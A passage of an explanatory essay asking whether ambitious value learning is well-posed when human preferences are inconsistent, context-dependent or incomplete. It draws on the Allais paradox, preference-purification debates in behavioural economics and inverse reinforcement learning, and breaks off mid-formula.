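# Is ambitious value learning well-posed if humans lack coherent utility functions?

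## What ambitious value learning asks for, and what would make it well-posed

Ambitious value learning is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. An AI would observe people's behaviour, infer an explicit utility function from it, and then act to make the value of that function as high as it can. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The AI researcher Rohin Shah defined the idea in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), part of *Value Learning*, an online sequence that investigates whether the approach is feasible.

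Ambitious value learning assumes that people have a utility function to infer. There are good reasons to doubt this, since people's preferences contradict one another, change with how a question is worded, and leave many options unranked. There may therefore be no utility function to learn, or many with an equal claim to being the right one. Whether a right answer exists comes before whether an algorithm could find it, because no amount of data can reveal a utility function that doesn't exist.

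### The proposal

Shah offers ambitious value learning as a candidate answer to the specification problem of defining the behaviour people would want from an AI, as opposed to building a system that behaves that way. Since only the definition is at stake, Shah's post allows unlimited computing power and any number of queries to people, although nobody will ever have these resources. The data can even include experiments in which a person lives in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with fake memories of their life so far, while the AI records what they do. These assumptions remove several practical difficulties, such as an AI acting on its utility function before the learning has converged, or a learned function failing in situations unlike the training data. If the problem has no good answer under these conditions, it won't have one with ordinary data either.

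The word "ambitious" refers to how well the AI must perform. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, is often used to imitate people, but a perfect imitator does only as well as the person it copies. Shah wants a function that captures "what humans care about", so that an AI that maximises it more capably than people do can improve the world for them beyond what they could manage themselves. To do this, the AI has to distinguish what people were trying to achieve from the mistakes they made.

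Narrow value learning aims only for behaviour that people want within a limited domain, such as choosing food that one person likes, and does not guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Ambitious value learning needs a function that ranks outcomes nobody has encountered yet, including some that people have not developed criteria for judging.

### Utility functions and the axioms behind them

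An AI that is unsure what its actions will bring about needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. The usual way to measure this is with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery giving a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

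The method works only if the person evaluates lotteries by their expected utility, meaning the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold, now usually stated as four axioms. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B, which rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B,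 for any C.

The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u exists such that, for any lotteries p and q over outcomes x₁ to xₙ,

p is at least as good as q exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ).

Preferences of this kind are coherent. The function is also unique, apart from the choice of zero point and unit, which is like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The holidays could score 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 3/4 and 1, and an AI maximising either version would act identically.

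The theorem gives an AI designer a target for anyone whose preferences are coherent, but it doesn't show that anyone's are. Shah notes that people often cite the theorem to justify building AI around a utility function, but adopts that model "by fiat" to see where it leads.

The money pump is an argument that people ought to satisfy at least transitivity. A person might find B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefer A to C. Starting with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. They now have A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Independence is harder to defend, and many people violate it in a famous pair of choices.

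### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised the example in 1952. The version below, with a hundred equally likely tickets, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) reproduces it.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500,000 dollars | 500,000 dollars | 500,000 dollars |
| B | nothing | 2.5 million dollars | 500,000 dollars |
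| C | 500,000 dollars | 500,000 dollars | nothing |
| D | nothing | 2.5 million dollars | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B. Half a million for certain looks better than a 10% chance of 2.5 million that comes with a 1% risk of nothing. Many of the same people prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of 2.5 million looks better than an 11% chance of half a million. Each preference seems sensible alone. Suppose, though, that a utility function u represents both. Writing amounts in millions of dollars, the preference for A over B means

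u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0.5) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0).

The preference for D over C means

0.10 u(2.5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5) + 0.89 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5).

The two results contradict each other. The derivation doesn't depend on how much the person likes money or fears risk, so no assignment of utilities to the three outcomes can fit both choices. As the table shows, tickets 12–100 pay the same for both options in each pair, and without that column A is identical to C, and B to D. Under independence, the shared column should not affect these people's choices, but it does.

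Savage thought the paradoxical choices were a mistake. He had made them himself, then reasoned that the shared tickets were irrelevant and switched from D to C. Allais disagreed, and Mongin argues from the historical record that Allais meant the example to describe a rational, very prudent person and not a common lapse. Mongin also finds a flaw in Savage's reasoning that the economist Ole Hagen had pointed out in 1972. The probabilities do not determine which tickets win. If D's ten winning tickets are moved to numbers 91–100, every probability stays the same, but the two choices no longer match once the shared tickets are removed.

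The experiments Mongin reviews do not vindicate Savage either. In a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, which used investments instead of prizes, about 40% of the subjects made paradoxical choices. In a later study, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to score general rules of choice as well as to choose, and concluded that many careful, intelligent people violate some of the axioms even on reflection. The samples were tiny (38 and 19 people), so the proportions mean little, but Allais's point requires only a few people who stand by their choices on reflection. The disagreement matters for a value learner because the same choices could reflect an error, which the AI should correct, or a considered attitude to risk, in which case correcting them would override the person.

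A different reply saves the utility function by describing the outcomes more finely. Walking away with nothing after turning down a certain half-million is arguably worse than walking away with nothing from a long shot, because it includes regret. If the two outcomes have separate utilities, the contradiction disappears. The model in Shah's post allows this, since it lets utility depend on the whole history of events and not just on the final state. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem that the same move can rescue any violation of any axiom. If outcomes can be described as finely as needed, some utility function will almost always fit, just as some reward function fits any behaviour, so we learn very little about what the person values from the fact that one exists.

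### Three defects in human preferences

The preferences in the Allais choices conflict even if the person holds them all at once, in one mood, with every option in view. A preference can also conflict with a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. He also describes a task in which children choose between two trays of treats and receive the one they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they know the rule, and end up with two. An AI that inferred their preferences from their pointing would conclude that they like having fewer treats. Sotala considers violations of the utility axioms far from the most serious problem with utility functions as a model of human values.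 He is more concerned that a utility function treats preferences as black boxes and leaves out the reasons behind them.

Context-dependence is a different defect, in which preferences change with framing, order or mood although the options stay the same. Economists have measured this effect in many experiments. Someone may have coherent preferences on both Monday and Tuesday but rank the same two jobs in opposite ways on the two days. The line between context-dependence and inconsistency depends partly on how the options are described. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks, and ends up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. One can simply call this a violation of transitivity. The philosopher John Broome would ask instead whether the comparison changes what the buyer sees in the car. If so, the description of the option should include that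 difference. Otherwise, the ranking should not change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) stresses that preferences also change systematically as people develop and gain experience. Much of that change is learning, so an AI that treated all of it as noise would discard part of what it was supposed to find.

Incompleteness means that a person has no ranking of some options. For example, someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. This differs from ranking the two equally. If they were exactly equal, teaching a third person to read would tip the balance, but a person with no ranking might still have none after that change. Many philosophers don't consider this irrational, because they think rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but doesn't require a judgement about everything. *Why AI Safety Requires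 Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the usual preference data for aligning AI systems come from people who had to pick an option and could not say that the options were incomparable. Forced choices can therefore record a gap in someone's preferences as a contradiction, and the paper adds that they can make a fully rational person look only partly rational.

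### Existence, uniqueness and stability

By the standard mathematical definition, which Jacques Hadamard proposed in 1902, a problem is well-posed when a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data, so that a slight change in the data cannot produce a very different solution. Problems that involve inferring causes from effects often fail this test. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar is well-posed, but inferring the earlier distribution of heat from the final temperatures is not, because very different starting distributions can lead to almost identical final temperatures. Ambitious value learning is also a problem of this kind, because it tries to infer values from the behaviour they produce.

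For values, the existence condition requires that some utility function represent what the person cares about. Inconsistent preferences directly threaten this condition, as the Allais inequalities show.

Uniqueness requires that there be exactly one such function, leaving aside the choice of zero and unit. Incomplete preferences threaten this. Strictly, someone who has them violates an axiom and so has no representing function, but decision theorists usually describe such a person by a set of utility functions, one for each consistent way of filling the gaps. The person's own preferences do not favour any of these functions over the others. Limited evidence also leaves more than one candidate, even when the underlying preferences are complete. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that the values a person can communicate are only some of the values they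 have, and that two accounts which agree on everything communicated can disagree about the rest, including new technologies and unprecedented catastrophes. Sotala gives an example from American law. Landowners traditionally owned the space above their land without limit, so when aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court had to decide whether every flight was a trespass. They decided it was not, but nothing in the old rule settled the question.

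Stability requires that the answer stay the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter, and context-dependent preferences make this hard to satisfy. If an AI learns one function from a series of questions and a different function from the same questions in reverse order, at least one of those functions reflects the order rather than the person's values. Deciding which changes should not matter takes more judgment than applying Hadamard's definition does. In physics, an instrument can measure whether a change is small. With values, somebody has to decide that question order is irrelevant and that a bereavement is not. Mathematicians usually handle an ill-posed problem by adding an assumption that picks out one answer, for instance that the solution is smooth. A value learner can do the same, but its extra assumptions are about what a person really wants.

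### Would a different life give different values?

Even with unlimited data, observing people across many simulated lives cannot produce a complete and consistent utility function. Such data seems to close part of the uniqueness gap, since we could learn what a nineteenth-century landowner would think of aeroplanes by watching the landowner in a simulated world that has them. But as Wei Dai pointed out in a comment under Shah's post, someone given different life experiences will end up a different person with different values, so the observations would produce a separate set of values for each life.

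Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories intact, and adding simulated experiences from there. He conceded that if different experiences make a different person with different values, then the search for the true human utility function is doomed, and so is any other scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility.

Dai was less pessimistic and sketched a two-stage solution. The AI would first learn only how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, perhaps in a safe setting with time to think and talk. It would then learn the full utility function from those lives alone. Shah replied that this is still ambitious value learning, with a built-in theory of error that people may be mistaken in anything they do except describing how they want their lives to go. Dai agreed that people are probably mistaken about that too. Shah thought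 the result might still come close enough to give people a great future.

Another commenter thought it trivially true that a different past would have produced different values, and that starting from the present person dealt with this. The harder case concerns the future. Shah said that a person who hears a convincing moral argument A but not B may settle on different life goals than if they had heard B but not A. The commenter accepted this but hoped that the order of arguments would rarely turn something important into something that does not matter at all. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for this.

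Shah went on to say that inconsistent values, values that vary with experience, and people changed by new circumstances are all ways of describing the same problem. They are related, but a solution would have to address them separately. A person could have a coherent utility function in each of two possible lives but want different things in each, so repairing the Allais choices would not decide which life should count. Choosing to rely on the person as they are today would also leave that person's Allais choices contradictory.

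Shah had a more general answer to people who doubt that a true utility function exists. He proposed dropping the phrase "true utility function" and speaking instead of a function that picks out whichever actions would lead to "the best possible universe". In principle, one could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. This only requires that the sequences can be ordered, which Shah found very reasonable to assume.

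The proposal answers one objection. People's choices may violate the axioms even if a sound ranking of possible futures exists, so the Allais choices alone do not prove that ambitious value learning has no target. But a function that gives 1 to the best sequence and 0 to everything else also satisfies the description, and it does not distinguish mild failures from disasters. Shah's reassurance that an AI which misses the target might do only slightly worse than the best depends on that distinction.

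One reader objected that the new phrase was as obscure as the old one, because ranking the sequences would involve hard judgement calls, and anyone making them would worry about getting them wrong by a standard nobody can properly describe. Shah granted that "best" was a normative word but held that some best way of making the calls exists in principle, though it may depend on human judgement. If it does, the doubts about preferences also apply to the ranking. No sequence is best if the ranking is circular at the top, and there may be several candidates and no winner if some of the top sequences aren't ranked against each other. If the ranking depends on which argument the judge heard first, the winner changes with the order of the arguments.

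## Coffee mugs, snacks and the search for true preferences in economics

Welfare economists, who assess whether policies leave people better off, have long relied on an assumption much like the one behind ambitious value learning. In the standard theory, people's choices reveal coherent preferences, and the utility function that represents those preferences also measures their welfare. Behavioural economists, who use psychology to study choice, have found that people's choices change with details that seem irrelevant to their welfare. Economists still disagree about what such choices reveal, and the same question arises for an AI that tries to learn values from them.

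### Three experiments

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment on how much students valued a coffee mug. They assigned the students to treatments at random. In one treatment, students chose between a mug and each of a range of sums of money. In another, students were given a mug and said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with a certain amount of money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, attribute the gap to the greater psychological weight of losses, since the sellers were thinking about losing a mug and the choosers about gaining one. Each student answered in only one of these ways, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random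 assignment makes it unlikely that the sellers happened to like mugs twice as much as the choosers did.

In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later, with healthy options such as apples and unhealthy ones such as Mars bars. Workers chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, for delivery at one of those two times, making four groups. For any given delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, presumably because most of them were hungrier by then. Expecting to be hungry next Tuesday afternoon is a reason to order something filling, but being hungry today isn't, because the snacks are familiar and people know that their hunger rises and falls during the day.

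The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found a third effect, preference reversal, in the early 1970s. They used pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one when they valued each bet separately. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $5, where each price is the sum they would find exactly as good as the bet. They then find the riskier bet as good as $5, prefer $5 to $4, find $4 as good as the safer bet, and prefer the safer bet to the riskier one. Their preferences are circular, even though only the way the experimenter asked about them changed.

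### What a conflict leaves open

If a mug is worth the same to a student however the experimenter puts the question, at least one of the two medians is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. People who have just received a mug may exaggerate what they would lose by selling it, or people who don't have one yet may fail to imagine how much they would enjoy it. The consistency axioms cannot settle this, because they apply only to combinations of preferences. A student who valued the mug at $3.12 in both treatments would satisfy them, and so would one who valued it at $7.12, just as reversing either of the Allais choices makes the pair consistent. An AI could average the two figures, but its answer would then depend on how many questions of each kind it happened to ask.

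In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira describes a woman called Norah who picks an apple over a Snickers bar a week in advance but takes the Snickers when the time comes. One could trust her first choice because she made it calmly, or her second because by then she knew how hungry she was. Each reason relies on a theory about which choices deserve trust, and her two choices don't support one theory over the other.

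Sometimes there is an independent standard. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Almost nobody would object to calling this a mistake, since we can safely assume that people would rather pay less for the same electricity. Infante and colleagues point out that the ranking of tariffs by price does not depend on what the customer thinks of them. No such ranking exists for mugs and money, or for apples and Mars bars. Infante and colleagues also give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child does want the chocolate and would enjoy it, so the parent is overriding a wish rather than correcting an error.

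Asking people how happy each option makes them does not supply the missing standard either. When people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time, so these judgements depend on context too.

### Purifying the preferences

Many behavioural economists have responded with preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without errors in reasoning, and measure welfare by how far those preferences are satisfied.

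The best-known version comes from *Nudge* (2008), by Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They imagine the director of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director can't simply give customers what they would choose anyway, because their choices depend on the display. Thaler and Sunstein advise a display that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves", meaning by the standard of the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The advice works only if those idealised choices don't also depend on the display.

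Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a more exact method in 2001, and it closely resembles what a value learner would have to do. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments with uncertain results, but the answers don't fit any single utility function. The doctor first fits the answers to cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose. The model includes a measure of how much more losses weigh than gains, and a function that converts each stated probability into the weight it carries in the person's decisions. The doctor then replaces both with what they would be for someone who maximised expected utility, and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

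Infante and colleagues ask where the error was. Prospect theory accounts for the Allais choices by typically giving more weight to the step from a 99% to a 100% chance of a prize than to the step from 10% to 11%. The method treats this unevenness as a bias. But the questions state the probabilities, and someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will say so if asked. They have no false beliefs about the probabilities, even though they choose as if they did. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's method comes closer to the tariff case. They infer a person's beliefs from bets, compare them with how often the events really happen, and work out what the person would have chosen with accurate beliefs. That corrects mistakes about the world but doesn't change the value the person puts on the mug.

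### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete preferences that don't vary with context, and the shell distorts them before they become choices. Behavioural economists don't believe that people are literally built like this, but their method works as if they were. In this picture, psychology explains all the errors, but nothing explains how the inner agent arrives at its preferences. Kahneman had similarly pointed out in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

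One candidate for the inner agent is System 2, the slow, reflective thinking that many psychologists contrast with the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues doubt that System 2 could be the inner agent. System 1 evolved first, and System 2 seems to have developed to help it with difficult problems, so there is no obvious reason why System 2 should be able to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

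Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary customer in the cafeteria, will take either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay a little extra to get it. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this knowledge determined which was better overall, he could work it out. But nobody has shown that there is a correct formula for weighing health against pleasure, so he may find that neither option is better overall. He still feels Joe's inclination towards the more prominent option, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. His choices can therefore depend on the display, as Joe's do.

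An economist could insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. We might be unable to find out what he would invent, and there is little sense in which Joe already had that preference.

The threat of a money pump doesn't show that Joe must have a hidden ranking either. Infante and colleagues mention someone who never exchanges anything. Such a person keeps a mug if they start with a mug and money if they start with money, so no single ranking of mugs and money fits their behaviour, but no trader can take anything from them.

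They do not object to a more modest kind of purification, which they call regularisation. An economist who studies where unemployed people live has to give each person one home, although some people have two and others none. The economist picks one so that the model will run, without supposing that it is the person's real home. A doctor could tidy up a patient's answers in a similar way. Mathematicians use the same word for the assumptions they add to ill-posed problems. An AI could regularise human choices to get a utility function, but part of it would come from the modeller.

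### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought this was enough to show that Joe cares more about health and appearance than about sweets, and that he would be better off with the fruit. He also suggested that economists could run experiments that present the options without bias. He considered the remaining objections familiar ones, namely that true preferences are hard to discover and that governments that act on them may not respect people's autonomy.

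In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply that their objection is more fundamental than this, because they see no general reason to expect that context-independent true preferences exist at all. They use preference reversal to challenge the idea of an unbiased experiment. Asking someone to choose between two bets and asking them to price each bet separately both seem like fair ways to find out which they prefer, but the two methods give different answers.

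They then fill in Joe's story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too rigidly to past resolutions. In the cafeteria, with the cake in front of him, he weighs all this and chooses the cake. Later, in front of the mirror and no longer hungry, he regrets it. But if he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman's argument requires that Joe's view at the mirror reflects his true preferences and that his choice in the cafeteria is an error. We could ask Joe which setting reveals his true preferences, but his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

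The story doesn't refute Hausman's original example. If Joe regretted his binges in every setting, even at the counter with the cake in his hand, his regret would be good evidence of what he wanted, and some addicts are probably in this position. Infante and colleagues show that inconsistent choices alone don't justify assuming that Joe has a true preference, though they don't prove that he lacks one. Regret settles the question only where it doesn't vary with context as the choices do.

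### Coherence without an inner agent

In a later defence of purification, *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) drops the idea that true preferences come from a special process of reasoning. Beck relies instead on structural rationality, which concerns only whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. To separate this from good reasoning, Beck imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers a fortune to anyone who believes p, believes that p implies q, but believes that q is false. If the money could save humanity, good reasoning might favour accepting, even though the three beliefs would still be inconsistent.

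Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those they would have if they were structurally rational but otherwise as close as possible to how they actually are. This definition makes sense even if no inner agent exists. In Hausman's example, Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and believes that the choice is up to him, but he intends to take the cake. His attitudes would fit together if he intended to take the fruit instead.

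Beck admits that Joe's attitudes would also fit together if he gave up his intention to stay healthy. Either way only one attitude changes, so neither version of Joe is clearly closer to the real one. Beck breaks the tie by appealing to the common knowledge that health is generally good for people. This requires him to assume that coherent preferences are only good evidence of what makes a person's life go well, and that satisfying them is not itself what makes it go well. A value learner that followed Beck would therefore need information about what is good for people from a source other than their preferences.

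In the mug case, a student who would value the mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser could become coherent by lowering the first figure or raising the second, and we have no such common knowledge about human welfare to favour either change. Beck also notes that purified preferences can change. If Joe's next slice of cake strengthens his taste for it and ends his conflict, the nearest coherent version of Joe becomes one who eats cake, although the day before it may have been one who eats fruit.

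### Four axioms that cannot all hold

Guilhem Lecouteux, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, later put the problem in formal terms with Ivan Mitrouchev. They define a context as the features of a situation that influence what a person chooses but are irrelevant to what is better for them. The economist decides which features are relevant. Suppose a voter leans towards a politician, Smith, partly because Smith's team has artificially raised his profile on social media. An economist who thinks Smith's profile shouldn't matter will count it as context. The economist may also think it relevant that Smith is manipulative, while the voter might regard that as an acceptable part of politics.

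The notation x Cₖ y means that the person chooses x over y in context k, and x Bₖ y means that x is better for them than y in that context. The four axioms connect these two rankings. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) state them most fully in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*.

| Axiom | Formal condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative individualism | x Bₖ y only if x Cⱼ y in at least one context j; and x Bₖ y whenever x Cⱼ y in every context j | Nothing is better for a person if they would never choose it, and whatever they always choose is better |
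| Behavioural context-independence | Cₖ = Cⱼ for all contexts k and j | The person chooses the same way in every context |
| Normative context-independence | Bₖ = Bⱼ for all contexts k and j | What is better for the person is the same in every context |
| Consumer sovereignty | Cₖ = Bₖ for every context k | Whatever the person chooses in a context is better for them in that context |

The first two axioms imply the other two. Someone who chooses the same way in every context will always choose an option over an alternative if they do so once, and normative individualism implies that this option is better for them. Choice and welfare therefore coincide, and neither changes with context. In standard welfare economics, where these conditions hold, it makes no practical difference which axiom justifies inferring welfare from choice.

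Suppose that choices differ between contexts k and j. Consumer sovereignty makes Bₖ equal to Cₖ and Bⱼ equal to Cⱼ. Since Cₖ and Cⱼ differ, Bₖ and Bⱼ must differ too, which violates normative context-independence. For example, suppose a student would keep a mug they own rather than take $5 for it, but would choose $5 over a mug they don't own. Under consumer sovereignty, the mug is better for them when they own it and the $5 is better when they don't. Under normative context-independence, one of the two is better in both contexts. Normative individualism is compatible with either answer, because the student chooses each option in some context.

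Behavioural context-independence is a claim about how people behave, and the experiments contradict it. An economist can preserve it only by discarding the choices that vary with context and ranking options by the choices that remain. For a student with both of the median valuations, neither the mug nor the money then ranks higher at any price between $3.12 and $7.12.

Purification gives up consumer sovereignty by accepting that people sometimes choose what is worse for them, so somebody has to decide which choices are errors. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatened 600 people, and 72% of subjects preferred a programme that would save 200 of them for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the options in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, 78% preferred the gamble. An economist can say that the wording should not matter,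 but cannot say whether these people should be cautious or bold. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross measure people's attitudes to risk in simple laboratory tasks and use them to judge choices outside the laboratory, such as which insurance to buy. They acknowledge that this standard is the economist's own starting assumption, and it works only for people whose preferences are already reasonably orderly.

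Without normative context-independence, no single ranking holds across contexts, so an AI has no stable function to maximise. Robert Sugden, another critic of the inner rational agent, accepts this and proposes that economists protect people's opportunities to choose instead of measuring their welfare. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that his proposal leaves no clear way to distinguish a baker who puts the best cakes in the window from a supermarket that uses scent to change its customers' moods.

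Dropping normative individualism would mean defining what is good for people without reference to what they choose. Kahneman did this when he proposed measuring welfare by adding up how pleasant each moment of a person's life is. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev reply that the theorist then decides what counts as a good life, regardless of what the person living it thinks.

*Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2022), the first version of their argument, called it an impossibility result in the subtitle but concluded only that a general method of inferring true preferences "might be impossible". The caution is justified, because the proof shows that consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence can't both hold when choices vary, and supporters of purification have already given up consumer sovereignty. The two axioms they want to keep are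 easy to satisfy together. One way is to use the person's choices in any one context to decide what is better for them everywhere. The ranking then stays the same across contexts, matches their choices in at least one context, and agrees with any choice they make in every context. If their choices in that context are coherent, they give a utility function. But the seller's context and the chooser's context both satisfy the axioms and give different functions, so the axioms are more of a problem for the uniqueness of true preferences than for their existence.

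A stronger result might come from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest treating each context as a voter. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- It gives a complete and transitive ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
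- It ranks one option above another if every voter does.
- It ranks any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two.
- It does not let a single voter decide everything.

Letting one context decide everything violates the last condition. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev sketch the parallel but don't develop it into a theorem about individuals. They cite earlier research suggesting that a combined ranking may be possible when a person's choices conflict only a little. The last condition is also less compelling within one person than in a society, because someone might be glad to have their sober choices overrule their drunken ones, and this would disenfranchise nobody.

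### Preferences that ought to vary

People approve of some of the ways their preferences vary with context, though both sides of the dispute over purification usually treat the effect of context as irrelevant to a person's interests. *Do I contradict myself?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone whose favourite film depends on their mood. They would like more control over their moods and might get rid of the worst ones, but they don't want to stop having moods. An AI that settled on one true favourite film for them would remove variation they wanted to keep.

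A utility function can accommodate this if it ranks combinations of film and mood, so that a comedy on a cheerful evening and a comedy on a gloomy one count as different outcomes. We could treat the mug the same way, as with regret in the Allais choices, and count owning a mug already and getting a new one as different outcomes. But the film-lover's meta-preference gives the AI a reason to include mood in the description of an outcome, whereas nobody in the mug experiment asked the students whether they wanted ownership to affect their valuations.

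There may also be no fixed preference behind a person's varying choices. A post on the LSE blog argues that basic desires, such as those for health and tasty food, are often vague, and that a person may have several acceptable ways of trading them off. Surroundings can then lead the person to choose one trade-off on Monday and another on Tuesday without making a mistake on either day. Inconsistency alone would not be evidence of error, although a false belief still would be. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, similarly objects that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. If this is right, the student may have no exact valuation of the mug for an experiment to uncover, in which case a method that returns one has added the precision itself. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) interprets the critique of the inner rational agent as claiming that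 true preferences are at least sometimes context-dependent, and examines what would follow for welfare economics.

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, the most recent version of the four-axiom argument, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) move away from the search for true preferences. They think economists should concentrate on what makes a choice an error and be explicit about the values behind their answer. They also judge purification more harshly than in 2023, when they credited the *Nudge* approach with respecting normative individualism. They now think it probably doesn't in practice, because it imposes a standard of consistency that people may not share.

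Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose replacing consumer sovereignty with a weaker principle, consumer autonomy. Under this principle, a person's choice can count as showing what is better for them only if they know about every contextual feature influencing it and accept that influence. Knowledge alone is not enough, since an addict may know exactly what is driving a choice and still wish it were otherwise. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would have people look at the same choice from several contexts, so that Joe at the mirror and Joe in the cafeteria can each question what the other takes for granted. The economist's job would be to tell people what is affecting their choices, rather than to guess what they would choose if nothing did.

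An AI could apply this to the mug by telling sellers that people tend to ask for about twice as much once they own one, then letting them answer again. Some would probably lower their price and others would stand by it. But Lecouteux and Mitrouchev give up normative context-independence as well as consumer sovereignty, so even a well-informed seller might give a different answer in another setting. Their principle does not determine which answer an AI should build into a utility function.

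## Inferring what a person wants when their errors are unknown

Economists who purify preferences need to know which choices are mistakes to correct them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an AI without this knowledge cannot work out both a person's wants and their errors from behaviour alone, however much it observes. They assume that the person has a reward function, which is a utility function that gives a number to each action in each situation. Even so, every possible reward function fits everything the person does, given a suitable account of their errors.

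### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers rewards from behaviour. Both use the same simple model of the world. A person is always in some state, such as standing at a cafeteria counter. They take an action, get a reward, and move to a new state that depends partly on chance. Their policy is the rule that describes what they do in each state.

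The method can be very useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the results improved route quality by 16–24%.

Any such algorithm has to assume something about how behaviour depends on reward. The earliest ones assumed that people always take the best action. Since people slip, many later algorithms assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of action a in state s as

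P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

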